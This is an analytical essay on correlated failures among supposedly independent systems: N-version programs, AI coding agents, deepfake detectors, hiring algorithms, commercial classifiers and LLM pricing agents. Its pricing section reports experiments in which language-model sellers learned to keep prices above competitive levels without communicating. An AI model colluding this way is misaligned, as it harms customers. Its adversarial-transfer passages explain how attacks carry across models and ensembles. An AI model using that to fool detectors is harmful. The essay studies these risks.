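About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, but the number of shared faults is a poor guide to how often programs will fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. This fault made programs fail together on only eight cases. Two other programs overlooked one way in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed whenever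 the second did.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Their advice mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how separate programs could fail together without any contact between their authors. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input, and let p be the average of θ over the inputs that the system meets. If a project picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

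average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

If two separate programs failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be just p², where p is the probability that either one fails on its own. This happens only if every input that comes up in use is equally hard.

Even a little variation matters when failures are rare. Suppose that each program fails on one input in 1,000. Those failures could be spread evenly, or they could all fall among a hard 1% of inputs, on which each program fails a tenth of the time:

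| Failures per million inputs | All inputs equally hard | Only 1% of inputs hard |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two programs at once | 1 | 100 |
| Majority vote of three | 3 | 280 |

An engineer who assumed the programs fail independently would underestimate the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 90. The vote would still remove 72% of the failures, so it could be well worth having. Voting increases failures only on inputs where most programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote of three fails on it 64.8% of the time, and adding more programs raises that rate.

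Knight and Leveson's baseline, like those that Jo and colleagues criticised, doesn't account for difficulty, so the excess of common failures could come from the problem alone and not from anything else the students shared. Even so, the excess shows that hiring more programmers in the same way won't produce independent failures.

Programs may fail together less often if teams develop them by different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to this case, in which each method has its own pattern of hard inputs. The variance in the formula for joint failure then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose that one method leads to failures only on very small numbers and another only on very large ones. Two programs, one built by each method, would never fail together, whereas programs that failed independently sometimes would.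 Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* makes the same point about deliberately diverse systems in general, though only as a theoretical possibility. The differences would probably have to be large, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults behind common failures.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

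In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and had each write one program from the original specification. The 48 programs that passed 200 test cases were then tested on a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

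The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like bad geometry rather than a fair reading of unclear instructions. It appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several of the coding tools, so variety in tools and languages did not prevent it.

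Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. An average program has 387 failures, 157 of them on these cases, and voting reduced the 157 only to 131. A group of three fails on all 419 cases if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 31% of groups, compared with 37.5% of single programs. Voting removed almost all of the other 230 failures, most of which came from one unusually bad program. It therefore protects well against picking one bad program, but only weakly against a mistake that more than a third of the programs make.

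### Attacks that carry over

The failures discussed so far were accidents on cases that came up at random, but an attacker looks for cases that cause failure. Geer and colleagues' 2003 warning about the dominance of Microsoft's products relied on the idea that an attack on one system will often fail on a system built differently.

Image classifiers are a good test of that idea because attackers can cause mistakes with slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Szegedy and colleagues first examined in 2014 how an example made for one neural network can also fool another with a different design or different training data, which researchers call transfer.

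A classifier that tells cats from dogs in effect draws a boundary between them in the space of all possible images. An adversarial example is an image that a small change has pushed across the boundary. Two models that learned the same task from similar images are likely to have similar boundaries, so a change that crosses one may also cross the other. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a version of this in 2015. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A change that lines up with one model's weights moves that model's score a long way, and also moves the score of any other model with similar weights.

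This makes transfer likely on average but not dependable. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool a model the attacker had not seen.

### What predicts transfer

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured which shared features make an attack on one detector more likely to fool another. Deepfake detectors are classifiers meant to tell real pictures of people from ones that AI has made or altered. The researchers trained 60 of them, covering every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector in turn, using two standard attacks, AutoAttack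 and CW–EOT, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised the original fake accepted the altered one as real. Both attacks worked almost every time on the detector they were made for. On another detector, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT, so differences between detectors did stop most attacks. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when two detectors had a feature in common, with the other measured features held fixed:

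| Common feature | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same set of fake images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences were statistically significant, but which were largest depended on the attack. Switching to a different network design would help a company a lot against AutoAttack but less against CW–EOT, for which shared data and pretraining mattered more.

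The result for pretraining is directly relevant to foundation models, because it suggests that further training on a specific task does not remove the weaknesses a model starts with. Most of those comparisons were between models with different network designs, which can't have started from the same weights. So it seems that two models can share weaknesses because they were first trained on the same data and task, even if neither is a copy of the other.

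Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same design respond to small changes in similar ways, and that shared training data leads detectors with different designs to rely on the same unreliable clues. They did not measure either effect directly. They also trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences between pairs may be due to chance. The detectors were not strong. Given a real image and a fake drawn from a mixture of all the fake types, the average detector scored the fake as more suspicious about 75% of the time. Better detectors might have more or less in common.

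Attacks on language models can also carry over from one model to another.

### Training an ensemble to have different weaknesses

If separately trained models share weaknesses, a developer can try to reduce the overlap by training the members of an ensemble together and penalising them for being vulnerable to the same changes to the input, as well as for being wrong. Ideally, any change that fools one member leaves the others unaffected, so they outvote it. This method applies the deliberate diversity supported by Littlewood's theory to defence against attacks.

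A fair test of such a defence has to attack the whole ensemble. Researchers can easily overestimate the defence if they only make adversarial examples for one member and check how often these fool the others, because the ensemble was trained to make that rare. A real attacker wants to fool the vote, and can look for a change to the input that works on most of the members at once. Such a change may exist even when examples made for one member rarely fool the rest.

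The deepfake experiment shows how much the choice of test can affect the measured success rate, although its detectors were not trained to differ from one another. Mamede and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the target was fooled by any altered version of an image, made for any of the other detectors by either method. This gave an average success rate of 96.4%. The rate was still 64.5% when they left out every detector that had the target's network design or had trained on all the fake images used to train the target.

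These figures are for an attacker with many attempts. Even the stricter count gave the attacker 60 to 80 versions of each image. If each version had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one out of 60 would work 95% of the time. Mamede and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. The figures are realistic for an attacker who can keep submitting images until one gets through, but much too high for an attacker with a single try.

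Making each model robust on its own may also reduce variety among the models. Adversarial training, a common defence, adds adversarial examples to the training data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that, by its measure, ordinary classifiers shared almost no sensitivity to attack, while adversarially trained classifiers consistently shared some, even when their designs differed. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial training could still be worthwhile, because a model that is much harder to fool may be safer even if other models share its remaining weaknesses. But a developer can't assume that several robust models will make up for one another's weaknesses.

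### How many tests it takes

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the research on separately written programs. It finds clear evidence that diversity makes a system more reliable than a single program, but no agreement about how much more. Engineers can't assume that the programs fail independently, so they have to assess how strongly failures are related among the particular programs in a system, which is hard.

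Independence is hard to confirm partly because it takes so many tests. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in a million demands. To be 95% confident from testing alone that joint failures are that rare, an engineer would need about three million random demands without one. Testing each program separately takes only a few thousand, which makes it tempting to assume independence.

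Random tests also don't measure how systems respond to attacks. Two detectors could process millions of ordinary images without both failing on the same one, yet both accept the same altered image. Measuring their diversity against an attacker requires attacking them together, and the result holds only for attacks no stronger than those tested.

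## Hiring, image-recognition and financial systems in use

Researchers who run their own tests can choose the cases and the attacks, but they can't use those tests to measure how often real people get the same bad result from one system after another. Measuring that requires records of each person's results across multiple decisions, and the companies that hold such records rarely share them. One exception is pymetrics, which sells screening software to employers.

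### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, just over half of which had annual revenue above $5 billion. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

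Pymetrics assesses job applicants using 12 or 16 short online games instead of résumés. The company designed the games to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores every applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation.

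Bommasani and colleagues count applicants without a model's recommendation as rejected. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters could not have read them all, but the researchers don't know what the employers did. They cite earlier research on positions with fewer applications, in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of candidates from the bottom half of the ranking. If recruiters here had independently shortlisted even 18% of the people without a recommendation, someone whom none of ten models had recommended would have had an 86% chance of reaching at least one shortlist. That figure is probably too high for positions with thousands of applicants, but it shows how much the results depend on treating a missing recommendation as a rejection.

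### Ten rejections out of ten

Most people in the data (84%) applied to only one position, so their results provide no evidence about repeated rejection. Only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them, or about 21 people, every time.

To work out how often this would happen by chance, Bommasani and colleagues took the rejection rates of the positions that each person applied to and assumed that the decisions were independent. They show the resulting chance rate for ten applications only on a graph, but it is easy to get a rough figure. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.02%:

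| Positions applied to | People | Rejected every time | Rough chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

At the chance rate, probably none of the 522 people would have had ten rejections. That rate is a rough figure, and it is too low if some people applied mainly to very selective positions. But the positions would have to be extremely selective to explain the result, since ten positions would each have to reject about 72% of their applicants to produce a rate of 4%. Bommasani and colleagues' baseline allows for differences between positions, and the observed rate significantly exceeded it for every number of applications they examined.

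Most of the repeated rejections came from different models by the same vendor. Although 42 models served positions at more than one company, very few applicants were judged by the same model at two employers.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to what the models have in common. Pymetrics stores an applicant's results for 330 days and reuses them for any other position the person applies to in that time, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. Models that give similar weight to the same results will usually reach the same decision. Someone who plays badly because of a headache may be judged on that result by other companies for most of a year. The employers share a test as much as an algorithm, so a paper exam that many of them relied on could have the same effect.

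These figures may be distorted because people decide for themselves how often to apply. Someone with several rejections has more reason to try again than someone with a job, so people with ten applications may not be typical. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran a simulation in which they picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. This produced results for 939 people, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models.

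Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also drew smaller sets of models for each person. They chose only models linked to those the person had really applied through, meaning that at least one applicant had applied through both. The share of people rejected by every model in their set fell below 0.1% only when the set contained 25 models. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

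### The missing comparison group

The chance baseline wrongly assumes that every applicant has the same chance of rejection at a given position. Suppose instead that 12% of applicants play the games in a way that gives them a 90% chance of rejection at any position, that everyone else has a 35% chance, and that the models' decisions about a given person are otherwise independent. The models would reject about 42% of applications overall. They would reject 9% of people with four applications from all four positions, and 4% of people with ten applications from all ten. These figures are close to the observed rates.

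Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, and acknowledge that they can't say whether the 12% who received only rejections would have done the jobs well. These applicants might have done most of the jobs badly, in which case a more varied set of screening tools would have rejected many of them too. Or they might be good candidates whom the games wrongly screened out, as critics of monoculture fear.

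Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of these companies may have used algorithms, but probably not all from one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name, race, gender and certain other details as coming from one person. Of the 318 such applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if companies decided independently. Of the 124 with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were close to what independent decisions would produce.

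Bommasani and colleagues suggest that clustered rejections may therefore be distinctive of centralised algorithmic assessment. But Kline and colleagues deliberately made their applications equally appealing, apart from the characteristics they were testing. Employers had no weak candidates to agree on, so their decisions were likely to look independent whatever software they used. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so even employers with nothing in common would often reject the same people.

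A better comparison group would be real people applying for similar jobs at employers that use several vendors. If about 4% of those who applied to ten positions were still rejected everywhere, reliance on a single vendor would not be the cause. Researchers could also ask the same people to take another vendor's test and see whether it rejects the same ones. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that employers could let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, which would help show whether the algorithm had been wrong about them.

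The data don't yet show that one vendor's dominance shuts people out. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary the researchers wrote for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says their findings suggest that "market concentration matters". But the study covers only one vendor and doesn't compare more concentrated markets with less concentrated ones. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence.

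Concentration is high in this industry. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 a larger vendor, HireVue, supplied algorithms to over 60% of the Fortune 100 and to eight of the ten largest American federal agencies. They point out that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers. This risk doesn't depend on whether HireVue's models make correlated errors.

### Racial disparities by position

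The study also found racial disparities, which it measured with the four-fifths rule from American employment law. The rule compares each group's recommendation rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants for a position and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. This is below four-fifths, so the position shows "adverse impact" on Black applicants, provided the difference is statistically significant.

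Pooling results across jobs can hide large racial differences within individual jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job recommends 70 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones, and the model for the second recommends 30 and 50. The pooled rate is 50% for both groups, but the ratio for the second job is only 0.6. Pymetrics had earlier pooled all its positions and found no adverse impact. In the new data, the pooled rates were also fairly close. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90.

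Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked at each position separately, using those with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race:

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% (82 of 772) | 5.3% (47 of 883) |
| Applicants from the group who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Applications from the group that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
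| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only 0.8% of positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants and 0.5% on white applicants. These figures are corrected for the number of tests, since some positions would look unfair by chance alone. Without the correction, the shares rise to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

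Stanford HAI gives 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, but they are shares of applications. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives 10.62% as a share of all the jobs in the data, but it is a share of the 772 jobs with enough information. None of these percentages is the share of Black applicants who lost a recommendation because of the disparity. The best guide to that is the 11,513 extra recommendations, which equal about 7% of all applications from Black people. The equivalent for Asian applicants is just under 4%.

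About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. They very likely undercounted the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on whether applicants who withheld their race did better or worse than those who gave it.

Applicants never gave their race to the games' models, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. In her interview with Smith, Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games record is a proxy for race. She mentions a balloon-popping game that measures risk tolerance, and a friend's remark that someone at the poverty line sees risk differently. The models also learn from each client's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. The study doesn't test either explanation. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's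 request for comment.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law. The four-fifths rule also may not apply to the many applicants who were outside the United States. The finding still matters for auditors. Bommasani and colleagues say the official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers, which could hide these disparities.

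The link between the disparities and monoculture is much less clear. The disparities concern one position at a time, and would be just as bad if each employer had built its own model. A shared test could spread one bias across many employers, but the study can't show that several vendors would have done better. Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, but the two studies measured discrimination too differently to compare their figures directly.

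### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

Different companies' systems can fail the same people even when the companies do not share a vendor. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Three recognised emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. Another group had tested the systems on 11 public datasets each year from 2020 to 2022, so the test cases did not come from the systems' customers.

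The researchers' measure of outcome homogenisation starts with how often all three systems for a task fail on the same case. They compare this with the rate for independent systems, which is the three error rates multiplied together. On a set of spoken digits, the error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%, so independent systems would all fail 2.7% of the time. The real systems all failed 12.9% of the time. Here are the results for one dataset from each task:

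| Dataset | Error rate of the best system | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Speech (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Text (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all 11 datasets, the three systems all failed together, and all succeeded together, more often than independent systems would. Having a choice of systems still had some benefit. The rate at which all three failed was often about half the error rate of the best system, so when the best system got a case wrong, at least one of the other two was right about half the time.

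As with language models, the baseline does not account for some cases being harder than others. Toups and colleagues chose it deliberately because they think difficulty depends on who is judging. They also examined difficulty using a set of faces that ten people had each labelled. The three systems failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that everyone labelled the same way, so difficulty for humans is only part of the explanation.

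Toups and colleagues also calculated how much the difficulty of cases would have to vary to explain the results. On a typical dataset, about a quarter of the cases would need an error rate about 3.5 times the average. If the average were 20%, that would mean 70% on the hard quarter and about 3% on the rest. They call these values extreme. The values seem less extreme for a dataset in which a quarter of the recordings are noisy, but that noise should be audible, so listening to the recordings would be a better test than fitting the formula.

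### Improvements that miss the worst cases

When a system improves, the customers whom every system fails tend to benefit less than the others it had failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every time a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, both of the system's rivals were also wrong on 27% of the cases it could have corrected, but on only 10% of the cases it did correct.

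Between 2020 and 2021, the error rate of Amazon's text system on one dataset fell by 2.5 percentage points. The system was six times as likely to correct a mistake when both rivals had got the case right as when both had got it wrong. It corrected 78 of the cases that all three systems had failed, but it began to fail on 78 others that its rivals already got wrong, so the number of cases that every system got wrong stayed the same.

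In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Connor Toups said that the users who need the most support get the least. That fairly describes the pattern in the test cases, but the study did not follow any users. The pattern could also arise among systems with nothing in common. If two rivals already handle a case, it can clearly be handled, while a case that all three systems get wrong may be blurred or have the wrong official answer, which a better model cannot correct.

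### Dermatologists and skin-disease models

People can also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues used 656 photographs of skin lesions, with biopsy results showing whether each lesion was malignant. Two well-known models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged every photograph. Both pairs made the same mistakes more often than independent judges would, and the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'.

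The two dermatologists were both wrong on 155 photographs, or 24%, both right on 356, and disagreed on the other 145. If they had made the same total number of mistakes independently, they would both have been wrong on at most 12% of the photographs. A second opinion would therefore have helped a patient less than if their mistakes had been independent, even though no algorithm was involved.

This is a reason not to assume that human judgment is naturally varied. It doesn't show that doctors in general are more alike than models, since there were only two of each. The dermatologists may have had similar training, or the photographs may have been hard. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because on photographs that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together no more often than chance predicts.

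The models showed a racial pattern that the dermatologists did not. Both models failed together at a rate 8.2 percentage points above chance on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below chance on the lightest. The dermatologists' excess over chance was larger than the models' for every group, but it did not vary significantly with skin tone.

### Does sharing components cause shared failures?

Toups and colleagues expected that common training data or components explained part of what they saw, but they couldn't test this, because the companies did not disclose how they had built their systems. The earlier experiment in *Picking on the Same Person* avoided the problem by training its own models. Its measure was a ratio:

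homogenisation = observed rate at which all models fail / product of the models' failure rates

A ratio of 1 means that failures coincide as often as they would by chance. For the commercial systems on spoken digits, the ratio would be about 5. But it can be very large when errors are rare. On another speech dataset, where two systems were wrong 1.5% of the time and the third 4.3%, the ratio would be around 200, even though all three failed together on only 0.2% of cases. The ratio is therefore best read alongside the number of people affected.

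To test whether sharing training data mattered, the researchers trained models to predict different things about the same person. With American census records, for example, the models predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate random sample of the same size. They were equally accurate either way.

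Training the models on the same small sample of records generally made them more likely to fail on the same people. The effect disappeared as the samples grew, since models learn much the same thing from two large random samples of one population. The experiment doesn't test what happens when companies use data from different populations, which may matter more in practice.

In the census data, joint failures clustered much more on individuals than on racial groups. The ratio for racial groups was close to 1, so a check for bias by race would have missed most of the clustering. But a failure here is any wrong prediction, even one that would help the person, such as an overestimate of their income.

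*Picking on the Same Person* then tested the effect of sharing a foundation model. The researchers trained models to detect whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from OpenAI's CLIP, and others were trained from scratch. The models that started from CLIP failed together less than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if sharing a foundation model caused shared failures.

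The researchers suggest that the models without CLIP picked up the same quirks because they were trained only on the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. This is plausible. All the models learned from the same celebrity photographs, so even those without CLIP shared training data. A common foundation model can make systems less alike if the alternative is for all of them to learn from the same narrow data.

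Keeping the foundation model fixed and training only a simple classifier on top led to more joint failures than letting further training change the whole model, both for photographs and in an experiment with the language model RoBERTa. But the number of changed parameters is a poor guide. A method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters untouched produced about as much homogenisation as one that could change them all. For language, the researchers could compare only groups (texts about men and about women), because each task used different texts.

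### Lending and financial markets

Lenders that share a model may all turn down the same person, as employers may in hiring. They may also lose money together. Suppose ten banks each lend to 1,000 people, and their shared model badly underestimates the risk for 50 of each bank's borrowers, all of whom work in the same industry. If that industry collapses, all ten banks lose money at once. If each bank's model instead underestimated the risk in a different industry, the banks might make just as many bad loans over time, but a single collapse would probably leave most of them able to keep lending.

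Trading decisions also move prices. If many funds' models react to the same signal by selling, the price falls, which may lead those models to sell more. This can happen even if each model is reasonably accurate on its own.

*Picking on the Same Person* mentions that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had raised a similar concern about foundation models. The paper's own financial evidence is an experiment on 1,000 German credit contracts. Models that shared training records again failed more often on the same people, but the researchers had trained those models themselves, so the result doesn't show how alike real lenders' models are. Toups and colleagues name lending as an area where every model might fail the same person, but they did not study any lender. Warnings like Gensler's are not evidence that harm has occurred, and none of this work traces an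 actual market disruption to shared AI models.

Tracing a sell-off to shared AI models would be difficult. Investigators would have to show that several firms relied on the same model or closely related ones, that the models gave the same signal, and that the firms acted on it. The hardest part would be showing that the firms would have behaved differently with separate models, because most investors sell when a large bank fails, whatever software they use. A count of the firms that buy from one supplier would help to show who is exposed to an outage or a common fault, but not whether their decisions are correlated, since one firm may use a model to answer customers' emails and another to trade.

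## Pricing experiments with identical and different models

Colluding on price takes more than making similar decisions, because rivals can undercut a seller that keeps its price high. Critics of monoculture argue that collusion is easier when all the sellers run the same model. Researchers can test this by rerunning a simulated market with different software, which they can't do with a real petrol or rental market.

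*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) explains why copies of one model might collude on price more easily than different models. To collude without communicating, sellers have to settle on the same high price out of many. Copies of one model are likely to choose the same focal price, meaning a price that stands out to all of them, such as a round number. Each seller also has to predict how its rivals would respond to a price cut, which is easier if they follow the same rule as it does. The decision-theory argument about near-copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma supports the same conclusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats diversity among AI systems as a barrier to collusion.

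Lee also gives an argument for the opposite view, that a model that tends to hold a high price and one that tends to follow might collude better together than either would with a copy of itself. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the usual conditions for collusion: a small group that meets repeatedly and can observe one another, clear joint gains, high barriers to entry, and a way to detect and punish cheating. Similarity might help sellers meet some of these conditions, but it is not one of them, and sellers who differ can also meet them.

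### Why undercutting may not pay

In most of these experiments, sellers set prices at the same time, see the results, and repeat this for hundreds of rounds, which economists call repeated Bertrand competition. Lee's version has four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Customers tend to choose cheaper products, but not always, and some buy nothing if prices are high. When all four sellers charge 1.33, none can gain by changing its own price alone, so this is the competitive (Nash) price. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05, the monopoly price. Each seller earns about 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price.

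If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34. Suppose the others then punish it by charging the competitive price forever. The seller gains 0.14 once but loses 0.12 in every later round. Whether the cut was worth it depends on the seller's patience, which economists measure with a discount factor. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 values a profit of 1 in the next round as much as 0.95 now, and a seller with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the current round.

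Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work this out for two sellers who can charge either a high price or the competitive one. The high price lasts only if both sellers have a discount factor of at least

(profit from cutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

With Lee's figures this is 0.14/0.26, or 0.54. One patient seller isn't enough, because an impatient rival will cut its price anyway.

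Rivals also have to notice the cut. If they notice only half the time, the expected loss is half as large, and the required discount factor rises to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.06), or 0.70. If they never notice, no amount of patience is enough. None of this requires the sellers to be alike. But Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory identifies prices that could last, not the price that particular sellers will reach. Similarity could still affect which price they reach.

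Researchers often summarise the outcome with a collusion index:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In Lee's market, the competitive profit is 0.0815 and the monopoly profit is 0.2011. If the sellers earn 0.17 on average, the index is 0.0885/0.1196, or 0.74, so they earn 74% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn. The index can be low even when prices are high, because customers stop buying if prices go far above the monopoly level. If all four sellers charged 3.00, each would earn only 0.034, and the index would be −0.40.

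### Identical sellers

The best-known experiment with identical sellers is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it after every round. Here, the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had just charged. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other responded with a cut that looks like punishment, and both later returned to the high price.

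In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market. They told each copy to maximise its long-run profit and gave it a record of recent rounds and its own notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. How far they rose depended on apparently harmless wording in the instructions. The models' notes included worries about price wars.

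These experiments show that identical sellers can collude, but not that being identical helps them do it. Identical sellers also don't always collude. Bichler and colleagues found that two identical language-model sellers kept prices high when each set a price every round and could see the full record of both sellers' prices. When two identical sellers instead chose a range of prices every so often, based on a summary of their own past profits, prices moved towards the competitive level.

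In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) gave every seller the same learning algorithm. They either kept each seller with the same rival throughout or regularly assigned it a new one at random. Keeping the same rival raised the collusion index by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The sellers were equally similar in both conditions, so similarity can't explain this difference.

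Prices also rose when sellers with a permanent rival couldn't see its prices or exchange messages with it, and so couldn't have punished it for a price cut. Arslan and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Prices may have risen because when one seller tries a high price, its rival earns more at the same moment, so both learn to value whatever they were doing. Prices could then rise together without either seller responding to the other. High prices between identical learning programs are therefore not enough to show that each program keeps its price high to avoid retaliation.

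### Different goals and information

Keppo and colleagues tested pairs of sellers that differed in one respect at a time. Most of the sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it chooses a price. The researchers instructed patient sellers to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to use 0. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

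| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise above competitive price | Approximate collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Larger and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes both sellers charged the average price.

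Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion, but their experiment shows only that impatience does. The mixed pair's 10% is below the 22% for two patient sellers, but it is close to the average of that figure and the 0% for two impatient sellers. Two equally impatient sellers would be even better for customers than a mixed pair.

The experiment on data access has a similar problem, because it had no pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. The theory predicts that such a pair would find it hardest to collude, since neither seller could detect the other's price cuts. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60. The other seller tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. Missing information seems to explain this better than a difference between the sellers does.

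Pairing the larger model with one of 14 billion parameters hardly changed the price, though the sellers took 458 rounds on average to settle instead of 195. This is a weak test of diversity, because both models came from the same family.

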